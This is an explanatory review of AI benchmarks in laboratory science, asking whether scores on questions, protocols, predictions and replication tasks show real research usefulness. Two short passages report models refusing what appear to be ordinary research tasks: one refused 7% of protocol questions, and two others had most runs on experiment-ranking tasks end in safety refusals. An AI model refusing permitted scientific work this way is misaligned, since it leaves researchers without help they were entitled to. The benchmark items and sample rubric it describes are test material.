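Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in quite different subjects. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used five known scores to predict the remaining scores of 27 newly released models, with a median error of 4.83 points. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component, which it interprets as general capability, accounts for about half the variance in its benchmark data.

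A biology score might therefore predict usefulness only because it reflects general ability, in which case a mathematics score might do just as well. To check, researchers can compute a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related once a third has been held constant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a biology score correlates at 0.7 with usefulness and at 0.9 with general ability, and that general ability correlates at 0.75 with usefulness. The partial correlation between the biology score and usefulness is

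(0.7 − 0.9 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.75²)) ≈ 0.09.

The biology score is still a good predictor here, but someone who already knew the model's general ability would learn almost nothing from it.

Few correlations have been published for biology benchmarks, and most compare scores on one set of questions with scores on another. Sha and Zhao measured how many independent ways the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, which include biology, chemistry and economics, distinguish models. The measure equals 1 if models rank the same in every subject and 14 if the subjects vary independently and equally. The result was 1.1, so on written questions of this kind, the biology score is almost interchangeable with the economics score.

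Results vary more for images. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on a four-part benchmark and found rank correlations between the parts ranging from 0.43 to 0.93. Three models were in the top five on every part, but the order below them changed substantially. An overall score would be enough to identify a strong model for looking at biological images, but not to choose between middling ones. None of these figures involves a laboratory outcome.

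### Questions and projects from the same research

Song, Lu and colleagues came closer to the direct test with the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, December 2025). They scored models on individual questions and on whole projects that required the same kinds of reasoning.

Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics started from research projects that interested them and divided these into scenarios, which are pieces of reasoning that recur in many projects. One project was retrosynthesis, in which a chemist works backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that can be bought. Its scenarios include choosing a single backward step, predicting the product of a reaction and explaining how the reaction happens. The experts then wrote questions for each scenario or adapted them from existing datasets, producing 1,125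 questions in 43 scenarios. Of these, 276 cover chemistry and 200 cover biology, on topics such as designing gene edits, finding the gene behind a genetic association and judging whether a molecule resembles a drug.

Song and colleagues compared ten models on the questions. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best biology score, 0.71 out of 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best chemistry score, 0.60. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on the general science questions of GPQA Diamond, so the research questions were harder for models of this class. Scores also varied widely between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis questions but only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a standard laboratory measurement, so a chemist who needed help with spectra would learn little from the average.

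In each project, a model proposed candidates such as molecules or protein sequences, and a program scored them. The model then received the best candidates and proposed new ones, and the cycle repeated. Of the eight projects, two were in biology (improving proteins, and choosing which genes to alter to produce a particular change in cells) and two were in chemistry (retrosynthesis and improving molecules). Because projects cost much more to run than questions, the main comparison covered only four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, and a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning.

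Question scores matched project results in several areas. The leading models did well on questions about molecular properties, gene manipulation and protein location in cells, and they also did well on projects that involved improving molecules, choosing genes and designing proteins. Models did poorly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most failed to beat a standard search algorithm on a related physics project.

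Retrosynthesis was an exception. The leading models scored highly on questions about single steps but struggled to produce valid routes with several steps, and they did not outperform older specialised software. Accumulating errors may be part of the reason. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will get all of a five-step route right only 44% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Song and colleagues also found that several newer models often wrote molecules in invalid notation when planning a route. GPT-4o had the best result, ahead of the newer GPT-5.

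The opposite happened with compounds that contain certain metals. No model was good at questions about their properties, such as the charge on the metal atom, yet GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each found the best of 1.37 million compounds for one property in fewer than 100 suggestions. The program corrected their bad guesses at once, so they needed only a sense of which direction to try next. That sense of direction probably helps less in a laboratory where each test takes a month and a project can run only five.

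Most of these comparisons are between topics, and they show that models as a group tend to do well on projects whose questions they can answer, with some large exceptions. A laboratory choosing between models needs to know whether the one with the higher question score also does better on the project, and the evidence for that is much weaker. No model led on all eight projects. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than its rivals on the questions but came in the top two on nearly every project where reasoning helped.

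Four models are also too few to measure how well question scores predict project results. Even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to above 0.99. The leading models had similar strengths and weaknesses, and they often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so there were fewer differences between them to compare with project results. A program judged the candidate molecules, so a project could succeed without producing one that works in a test tube. The study is good evidence that, at least for 2025 models, scores on separate steps can be a poor guide to performance on the whole task, but it does not establish how well scores rank models by usefulness.

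### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

If two tests of the same skill give opposite results, at least one of them should be a poor predictor. For example, according to *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, March 2026), CORE-Bench Hard shows AI systems reproducing scientific research, but ReplicationBench shows them performing poorly at the same task. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at least one of the two benchmarks does not adequately capture this ability.

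*CORE-Bench* (2024) and *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) set different kinds of tasks. *CORE-Bench* draws on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the Hard version, the agent receives a paper's code and data, and it has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. *ReplicationBench* has 111 tasks drawn from 20 astrophysics papers. The agent receives the data and the paper with its key results removed, but it has to write the code itself. Experts thought some of these tasks would take a person several weeks.

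The dates differ as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the seven models tested on ReplicationBench in 2025, averaging 22%. The near-perfect scores that Nadgir and colleagues reported in June 2026 came from newer models on a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it includes CORE-Bench Hard results for five of those seven models: o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. With one standard harness, they scored between about 18% and 36%. None of them can have averaged more than 22% on ReplicationBench, so these models did badly on both tests, and most of the apparent contradiction disappears.

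Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% on the corrected benchmark with the harness the leaderboard had used and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex. The subject probably matters less. Nadgir and colleagues also tried 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, and agents using Codex scored between 84% and 100%. Only five were in physics, but the result suggests agents can handle unfamiliar fields when someone supplies the code.

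Somebody would have to run the June 2026 agents on ReplicationBench to find out how much harder it is to work without the code. Both benchmarks could be valid for different purposes. CORE-Bench is more relevant to a biologist who wants to rerun another group's published analysis, and ReplicationBench is more relevant to one who has only the paper and the raw data.

Nadgir and colleagues also measured usefulness directly, in a small randomised experiment on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. People working with an agent reproduced the results in less than half the time people took alone. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent were unfinished at the three-hour limit. Agents that do well on this benchmark can therefore save people time on similar work. But the experiment compared working with an agent to working without one, so it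 doesn't show whether an agent that scores 97% saves more time than one that scores 85%.

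## Knowing biology and choosing the next experiment

An agent that reproduces a published analysis follows steps that someone else chose. Researchers working on their own projects must choose the next experiment or compound based on incomplete evidence. Many benchmark questions test facts relevant to these choices, but a model can know the facts and still choose badly.

### What happens at a decision point

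The student whose seven PCR tubes all gave a band, including the control with no sample, has a small decision to make. The table shows what the student has to do and how much of it can be tested with recall questions, which a person could answer from a good textbook.

| Step | In the PCR case | What a recall question can test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence | See that every tube gave a band of the expected size | Whether a model knows what a band means |
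| Notice what is wrong | Realise that the control should be blank | Whether it knows this, but not whether it would look |
| Form rival explanations | Stray DNA in the water, the primers or the enzyme, or a splash from the next tube | Whether it knows the common causes |
| Choose the test that separates them | Repeat the control several times, replacing a different reagent each time | Whether it recognises a standard test, but not whether it would put that test first |
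| Predict the result | If the water is to blame, only the tube with fresh water will be blank | Whether it knows the results of old experiments, but not of this one |

The multiple-choice version of this problem mainly measured knowledge of causes and left out the alternatives to running a test. The student could throw away every reagent and start again, which would probably solve the problem by the next day without revealing its cause. Whether that is better depends on the price of the enzyme, how much sample is left and who else uses the same bottles, and none of these details are in a textbook.

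### Twenty decisions from laboratory records

Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data and tasks for AI developers, built *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) from 20 decision points in real laboratory records from drug discovery and genomics. The benchmark was announced in September and is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. In each task, an agent receives the records the laboratory had at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and must commit to a next step. Each task has 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on what the laboratory decided, 406 in total.

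GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%. Grok 4.7 (29.6%), Muse Spark 1.3 (28.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (18.4%) were well behind.

The agents passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. On the 70 criteria about experiment design, Opus 5.5 passed 9%, or about six, and no other agent passed more than 3%. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Astra and Opus 5.5 each passed nearly half of the criteria that weren't about experiment design.

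In one task, four treatments killed cells, and one of them strongly activated genes controlled by NF-κB, a protein involved in inflammation and cell survival. The records didn't show whether this activation caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents thought of both explanations and designed an experiment to distinguish them, but ranked it second. Their only mistake was in choosing which experiment to run first. This would hardly matter in a laboratory that could run both in the same week, but if each took a month, it would delay the answer by a month.

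The agents failed differently in another task, where they chose badly because they misread the evidence. The laboratory was using an enzyme to cut DNA into short fragments for sequencing and had to pick the best conditions. All five agents chose a condition in which the most common fragment was 238 letters long. They ignored a broad shoulder on the same trace, which came from DNA that the enzyme had not cut properly. The laboratory chose a condition with a peak at 210 letters and no shoulder. Interpreting evidence and choosing what to do next are therefore less separate than the averages suggest.

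Each agent attempted only 20 tasks, once each, and the 95% intervals for the two leaders run from 34% to 48% and from 33% to 49%. Gamow Labs also reworked tasks that a model solved trivially, so 41% does not estimate how often agents would choose well in an ordinary laboratory. The company has an interest in the result, since its announcement ends with an offer to produce more such tasks. The contrast between identifying and choosing is harder to dismiss because both kinds of criteria come from the same tasks and runs, although the reworking may have widened the gap.

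### Changes that scientists made to protocols

Benchling, which makes record-keeping software used by many laboratories, found a similar pattern in experimental protocols. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, August 2026) compared published protocols with the versions scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols. In each task, a model receives the published protocol and a scientist's question about it. A rubric gives credit for addressing the scientist's change and its effects on later steps.

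Nine models with internet access answered every task ten times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.1% and Kimi K3 at 45.7%. The lowest scorer was Gemini 3.6 Flash at 34.1%, which refused 7% of the requests and got zero for those.

Most of these tasks test the earlier steps at a decision point. The main job is to check a plan in 38 of them, interpret a result in 35 and find the cause of a failure in 29. Only 4 mainly ask for a follow-up experiment. Even so, when Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed the failures, they found that models reasoned comparatively well from evidence to a conclusion but did worse when the answer depended on which approach an expert would consider most likely to work. That judgment is partly tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. Singhal's examples in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* include models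 treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it was not, and missing small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

Singhal co-founded Benchling, which offers to help others evaluate AI, so the company too benefits from showing that models need more work. Still, two companies with different records and models reached similar conclusions.

The absolute scores are less informative than the pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not measure how human experts would do, so a competent scientist might score above or below 59%. The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, the average score rose by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 5's own score rose by 10.6, but the order of the models barely changed.

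### Predicting the result

Predicting results helps a researcher choose experiments. An experiment can separate two explanations only if they predict different results, and a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. Its 405 questions came from papers that first appeared after March 2025, and the models could not search the web. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the outcome, as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a written prediction. Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, scored between 14% and 26%. Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 25.3% and Llama 3.1 8B last with 14.7%. Llama's score is close to what guessing would produce. About 40%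 of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, so if each has one right answer, blind guesses on those alone would give a total score of 10% to 13%.

Human experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, scored about 20% on questions in their own fields. They did better in physics (26%) and biology (23%) than in chemistry (9%).

The best models slightly outscored the experts, but the experts were much better at judging which of their predictions were right. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered infeasible and about 80% on those they considered most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

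Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible experiments, and an expert identifies 20 as predictable. The expert predicts 16 of those 20 correctly, and 4 of the other 80. The laboratory could reasonably skip the 20. If a model also predicts 20 of the 100 correctly but doesn't indicate which, the laboratory still can't skip any. The experts' group of predictable questions can't have been much larger than in this example, because 80% accuracy on 20% of the questions and 5% on the rest already gives the overall score of 20%.

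The models, too, were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible. A scientist might therefore get some value from a model's predictions by asking it only the questions they judge feasible.

Scores on academic questions predicted this ability only moderately well. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between models' scores on SciPredict and on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. With 15 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.79, so the relationship could be strong or absent.

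Newer models are still unreliable at ranking experiments, even with tools. In *Science Prediction Universe* (November 2026), Tu, Liu and colleagues gave agents eight hours, a web connection and a graphics processor to predict how experiments would rank by their measured results. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, differing only in the base added, by how much product each gave. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders. The best of 13 agent configurations averaged 0.478 on the public tasks, which corresponds roughly to ordering a pair of experiments correctly two times in three.

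Tu and colleagues tried to prevent agents from finding the answers online and included 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. Twelve of the 13 configurations did significantly better than chance on these tasks, which they could not have done by remembering published results. GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its maximum effort setting as at its medium one, with no detectable gain. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are incomplete because most of their runs ended in safety refusals, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine.

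The agents' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). They often relied on the same simple assumptions, such as that one property always increases with another. On LabBench too, all five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, compared with about 59 if their failures had been unrelated. A second model is therefore less likely to catch the first one's errors than a laboratory might expect.

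### Was the laboratory right?

An agent earns marks on LabBench by making the same choice as the laboratory. But laboratories sometimes choose badly, so an agent with a better idea would lose marks. Laboratories also sometimes choose well for reasons that were never recorded, such as already having a reagent in the freezer.

This objection has some force for the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Five agents had 65 chances in total to agree with the laboratory and never did. If each criterion had required only a choice among three candidates, random picks would have agreed about 22 times. Reworking the easy tasks may have removed some agreements. Otherwise, the agents shared a preference that the laboratories did not, and the score doesn't show which preference was better. Reilly and colleagues describe only two examples in detail, both chosen by the company. In these,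 the laboratory's choice is easy to defend, since the NF-κB test could reveal a cause and the uncut DNA was a visible fault.

At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each BenchBench-Protocol task, and Sivakumar and colleagues kept only the tasks whose rubrics the reviewers rated highly for accuracy. This review makes it likely that the scientist's change was sound, but another change might have worked as well.

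A better solution is to grade agents on what turned out to be true. One way is to have them run experiments on a simulated system whose workings are known, as in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*. Such systems are inexpensive to test, but their results follow rules that somebody wrote. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, November 2026) stays closer to real laboratories. Its 52 tasks, 20 of them in the life sciences, come mostly from research records in which the answer emerged later. The agent receives what the laboratory knew at some point and designs its own experiments within a budget. A second agent plays the laboratory and returns the recorded result or, if nobody ran that experiment, one calculated from nearby measurements. The first agent's final report must match what the laboratory eventually found and include evidence from the agent's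 own experiments.

Agents could succeed without copying the expert solution, and 36% of the experiments in their successful runs had no counterpart in it. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 averaged only 45.0 out of 100 overall and 48.0 on the life-science tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2 and 44.5. One mistake on a core point reduces a task's score to zero, but the expert solutions averaged 97.8 under the same rules. The agents' difficulty with experimental decisions therefore can't be explained only by their departing from a laboratory's habits.

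Without data or tools, Opus 5.5 recalled the published conclusion for none of these 52 tasks and worked out the answer for only 2.

Wan and Zhu also examined the 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that required experiments. Experimental decisions caused 12 of these failures, and in 7 of those the model had accepted an explanation without testing it against an alternative. For example, an assay of the sugar stored in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 ruled out the pipettes after checking them with water, but it never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount. When Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for 8 failed runs that had used nearly all of theirs, only 2 succeeded.

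These results also show a problem with grading plans, as LabBench does. Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run. In the runs, it earned 87% of the available credit for decisions that the plan stated in full, and 62% for decisions that the plan did not mention. A benchmark that graded only the plan would have given it no credit for the unmentioned decisions. Less often, the plan stated a decision in full but the run lost credit on it. This happened with 11 decisions, and in 9 of them the model carried out the right experiment but misread the results or reported them badly.

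### Reasoning or prompting?

Agents might choose better experiments if they were given better prompts. Reilly and colleagues tested this on five LabBench decisions that every agent had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task that pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. Astra then made the same decision as the laboratory in all five tasks, and its average score rose from about 33% to 64%. For the NF-κB task, the added sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and the score rose from 20% to 75%. For the DNA-cutting task, Astra was told to judge each trace by its whole size distribution. Its score rose only from 35% to 40%, even though it switched to the laboratory's choice.

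Astra attempted each hinted task only once, but luck is unlikely to explain the results. Even if it had a one in three chance of getting each decision right on a second try without a hint, its chance of getting all five right would be 1 in 243.

Because the hints contained no biology, Reilly and colleagues concluded that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. That seems right, but whether better prompts would close the gap depends on who can write them. The sentence about causes and bystanders is general advice that a laboratory could include in its instructions for every project. But only someone who had noticed the shoulder, or had seen the agents miss it, would think to write the sentence about the size distribution, and noticing the shoulder was the hard part. The people who wrote the hints knew both the laboratory's decision and the agents' mistakes. A stricter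 test would fix one general checklist in advance and use it on all 20 tasks. It would also include some misleading hints, to check whether the agent weighs a hint or simply follows it.

Sehwag and colleagues found something similar with SciPredict. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, and most models benefited from being given facts they had demonstrably learned already. But accuracy usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes. They had learned many of the relevant facts but could not identify which ones mattered.

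Repeated attempts also produce better answers than a model usually gives. Choosing the best of ten answers to each BenchBench-Protocol task would raise Claude Opus 5's score from 59.2% to 75.3%. This assumes that the judge can always recognise the best answer, and a scientist who could do that would need the model less.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with training. Each question in its benchmark, from October, contains a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees results from up to 16 related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Its Brier score is the average of (*p* − *θ*)², where *p* is its estimate and *θ* is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. Half the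 hypotheses are true, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not significantly beat that. They gave the true hypothesis a higher probability than the false one in about three out of four pairs, but their probabilities were generally too low. Instructing the models to start from 50% made the probabilities somewhat more accurate but the ranking worse. Training helped more than this instruction did. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on tens of thousands of such cases. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked about 82% of pairs correctly.

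Igoe and colleagues then used a trained model to choose experiments by calculating which one was expected to give the most information about the hypothesis. It gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. Some of that advantage may come from the calculation rather than the training, since the frontier models were simply prompted to choose. The training also carried over only partly to new kinds of data. When they trained a model on two of their three fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities remained sensible but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses, which apparently requires knowledge of the field.

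Training of this kind needs many experimental results, which arrive much more slowly in biology than in AI research. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test on AI research tasks from October, researchers asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much of a result was due to chance. These experiments are computer programs, so they are fairly easy to repeat, whereas biologists have to grow cells first.

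## Benchmarks built from real research tasks

Running a new experiment for every test question would be slow and expensive, so designers have tried other ways to make benchmarks more like research. They have asked working scientists to write tasks, supplied raw data in place of published figures, let models answer in their own words, and had agents repeat whole studies. These changes fix faults in multiple-choice tests but tend to make grading harder.

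### Tasks from working scientists

Question writers may test whatever is easy to ask if they don't have a particular job in mind. Before building LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues surveyed life scientists about their work and sorted the replies into seven workflows: evidence handling, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients), and scientific communication. Then 173 scientists with doctorates and at least two years in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies wrote the 750 tasks. Just over half of the tasks come with material such as gel images, sequence files or papers. The model can search the web, but it gives a single answer and cannot ask the scientist to clarify.

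A separate group of 453 experts rated the finished tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they reflected realistic work. But realistic tasks don't necessarily represent how scientists divide their time. Many scientists spend a large part of their time writing, yet according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), only 9 of the 750 tasks, about 1%, are in scientific communication. Every task counts equally towards the overall score, so a model's skill at explaining results hardly affects it.

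### From a prompt to a score

One published task concerns PILRA, a protein on microglia (the brain's immune cells) and other immune cells. People with one version of the PILRA gene have a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. The protein made from that version binds its partner molecules about half as strongly, so an antibody that blocks PILRA might protect other people.

The antibody does not recognise mouse PILRA, so researchers put human microglia into mice that develop Alzheimer's-like plaques and have a weakened immune system. Microglia without PILRA moved towards plaques more readily, and the brain was less inflamed. The antibody had the same effect on normal human microglia. The language model has to assess whether this is enough proof of concept in a living animal to support the antibody as a treatment, how strong the evidence is, and what the main limitations of the mice are.

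The table paraphrases the whole rubric and scores an invented response that makes seven of the eleven points.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment is not sufficient proof of concept | 5 | 5 |
| The weakened immune system leaves out immune cells outside the brain | 5 | 5 |
| The mice do not fully reproduce the inflammation of Alzheimer's disease | 5 | 5 |
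| The experiment is biased towards effects on microglia | 9 | 9 |
| Neurons and microglia do not interact fully as they would in a patient | 8 | 8 |
| The experiment cannot show the gap between a helpful dose and a harmful one | 9 | 9 |
| Antibody that binds PILRA elsewhere in the body may leave less for the brain | 9 | 9 |
| PILRA restrains inflammation outside the brain | 9 | 0 |
| PILRA limits the entry and activity of several types of white blood cell | 4 | 0 |
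| PILRA affects T cells through other blood cells | 4 | 0 |
| Blocking PILRA may have opposite effects in the brain and elsewhere | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **72** | **50** |

The response scores 50/72 (69.4%) and fails, because the pass mark is 70%. One more sentence about white blood cells would have raised the score to 75%. All four omissions concern what PILRA does outside the brain, so the response lost 22 points because of a single gap in knowledge.

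The conclusion is worth only 5 points, so a response that met every other criterion but called the experiment sufficient would score 93%. A company deciding whether to develop the antibody would care most about whether the experiment is sufficient. The rubric also gives no points for identifying strengths of the evidence, such as the human genetics, and doesn't deduct points for irrelevant limitations. A model can therefore score well by listing as many weaknesses as possible, even though a scientist would then have to work out which two matter.

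A rubric removes the options that a model could guess from and gives some credit for a partly correct analysis. But someone has to decide how much each part of the answer is worth, and a grader has to judge whether the response contains that part.

### Grading checks and results

Small differences between graders matter when a single criterion can decide whether a response passes. Liu and colleagues had reviewers check that the criteria were objective, and they required at least 90% agreement among experts on each task. That agreement was about the task, and two people who agree on a rubric can still score the same response differently. To check for this, Liu and colleagues had experts grade a sample of responses and compared the results with the automated scores. They say they report the correlation, the average error and the agreement on passes and fails, but their paper contains no figures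 for these. The missing figures could matter, because changing the grader on part of BenchBench-Protocol, Benchling's benchmark of laboratory protocols, moved the average score by nearly six points.

In June 2026 GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. OpenAI breaks down GPT-Rosalind's results by workflow, by material and by the kind of answer required:

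| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Scientific communication (9 tasks) | 71.1% |
| Translation | 57.7% |
| Text only | 45.1% |
| Design and optimisation | 30.7% |
| Analysis | 30.3% |
| With files or web links | 28.1% |
| Answer is an exact sequence or structure | 24.0% |
| Answer is a number | 14.8% |

The model's higher scores on translation than on analysis may partly reflect stricter grading of the analysis tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges. A response to the PILRA task, which is a translation task, can pass with nearly a third of the points missing, while an analysis answer with a wrong number fails. The remaining failures still matter, because a DNA design with one wrong letter may be useless to the person who orders it.

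A model's overall rank is also only a rough guide to how well it does on particular tasks. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro finished third overall but did better than every other model on 214 tasks.

### Raw images and readings

The student with the seven PCR tubes has only a photograph of a gel, in which the last band may be faint. BioBasicsBench, the wet-lab benchmark that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, puts agents closer to the student's position by giving them gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. According to the Chinese technology article *AI科学家的最后一关* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), OpenAI worked with Ligo, an enzyme-design company, to draw the 100 tasks from real experiments.

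A model working from raw data doesn't get the help of a scientist who has already picked out the clearest image for a paper, but the correct answers can be less certain. If two experienced scientists disagree about whether a smear is a band, a model may lose credit for a sensible reading, unless a later experiment settled the question. Tasks from one enzyme company may also be a poor guide to a model's usefulness in laboratories that work with mice or human tissue.

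### Simulated data with one right answer

The problem with answer keys gets worse when an analysis has many steps. Suppose an analysis requires six choices, and a competent analyst has an 80% chance of agreeing with the author of the key on each. If the choices are independent, the analyst will agree on all six only 26% of the time. If any disagreement changes the final result, a benchmark built this way would mark competent analysts wrong about three-quarters of the time.

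Li and Ho (2026) avoid this in *GeneBench-Pro* by simulating the data. Because they choose how the data are generated, they know which faults the data contain and which analysis recovers the right answer. They check that plausible but wrong analyses give clearly different answers, and that choosing a slightly different reasonable cut-off has little effect on the answer. Each of the 129 problems has 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of 6.

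In one problem, the agent has to estimate a couple's risk of having a child with a recessive genetic disease when one of them has tested negative as a carrier. A child can have the disease only if both parents are carriers. The agent must separate real deletions in the gene from lookalikes elsewhere in the genome, use control samples to work out how often the test misses a carrier, and estimate how common carriers are among all potential partners. Only some of those partners have been tested, and they are not typical of the rest. An agent that does everything else correctly but uses only the tested partners gets the wrong risk and no credit, though the same work might have earned most of the points on LifeSciBench.

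GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting and 31.5% in its Pro version. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%, GPT-5.5 12.0% and GPT-5.2 4.9%. With up to ten attempts per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on 45.7% of the problems and solved another 30.2% at least half the time, so its success depended much more on the problem than on luck.

Li and Ho compared selected runs and found that weaker models often noticed and cleaned up a fault in the data but then used an unsuitable analysis. In a problem about measuring a protein from six of its fragments, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both removed four bad calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol found that two of them disagreed with the others and left them out. Reilly and colleagues saw a similar gap between identifying a problem and choosing how to handle it in real laboratory records,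 so the gap is probably not due to simulated data alone.

A simulated problem can still have a wrong answer key. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two because of fatal flaws. Another problem named a standard method for estimating genetic correlation, but the reviewer found that its answer key came from a different calculation. Li and Ho fixed that problem, but 47 of the benchmark's 129 problems had no outside review.

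Simulated data may also be too tidy. Every prompt describes the data as coming from a real experiment, but the designers planted the important faults, and an agent can find them using the files it has. In a real project, an odd pattern may mean nothing, or its explanation may be in a lost notebook. Li and Ho acknowledge that their problems don't reproduce the missing documentation, scale and peculiarities of real studies.

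### How much time would an agent save?

Reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026). Li and Ho estimate 10 to 40 hours. Neither source gives measured times for people working on the problems. OpenAI argues that even partial automation could be valuable, because the expert's time would cost thousands of dollars and an agent's attempt costs a few dollars.

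Whether an agent saves an expert time depends on how long it takes to check the agent's answer. Suppose an analysis takes an expert 30 hours, the agent is right 28.7% of the time, and a wrong answer saves the expert no time. Using the agent then saves time on average only if checking takes less than about 8.6 hours (0.287 × 30). If the only way to check the answer is to repeat the analysis, the agent saves no time.

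### Answers from experiments

Another way to avoid relying on expert opinion is to ask about independently established facts. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 such questions, which domain experts wrote about real data. For instance, the model has to identify the virus infecting a patient from RNA sequences, and a PCR test has already confirmed the answer. The model can use any method, because only the final answer counts. The author of each question also had to show that the data contain the relevant signal.

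Each question needs an established answer, which limits what the questions can be about. Other examples ask which organ some cells came from or which gene researchers had switched off. The laboratory that did the experiment usually knows the answer already, although a model that can work it out might catch a mislabelled sample. Anthropic also describes the question of why the diabetes drug metformin helps some patients and not others, which researchers have studied for years. That question could not be in the benchmark because nobody has established the answer.

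Anthropic asked up to five experts to try each question. For 76 questions, at least one expert succeeded, and for the other 23, none did. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts at those 23, which Anthropic presents as outperforming panels of experts. The model did solve questions that no expert had solved, but the comparison is biased against the experts because Anthropic chose the 23 questions they had failed. If five experts each have a 20% chance of solving a question, all five will fail about a third of the time, and a sixth expert might then succeed.

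The models were also less consistent on the difficult questions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted every question five times. Of the easier questions it solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the difficult questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. A scientist who runs the model once has no simple way to tell whether its answer is reliable.

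*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the results from published papers, and the answer key does not depend on what an expert expected. But with only 21 results, a model that predicted about half of them correctly would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points either way. An experiment can also give a misleading result, which would still count as the right answer.

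### Whole studies

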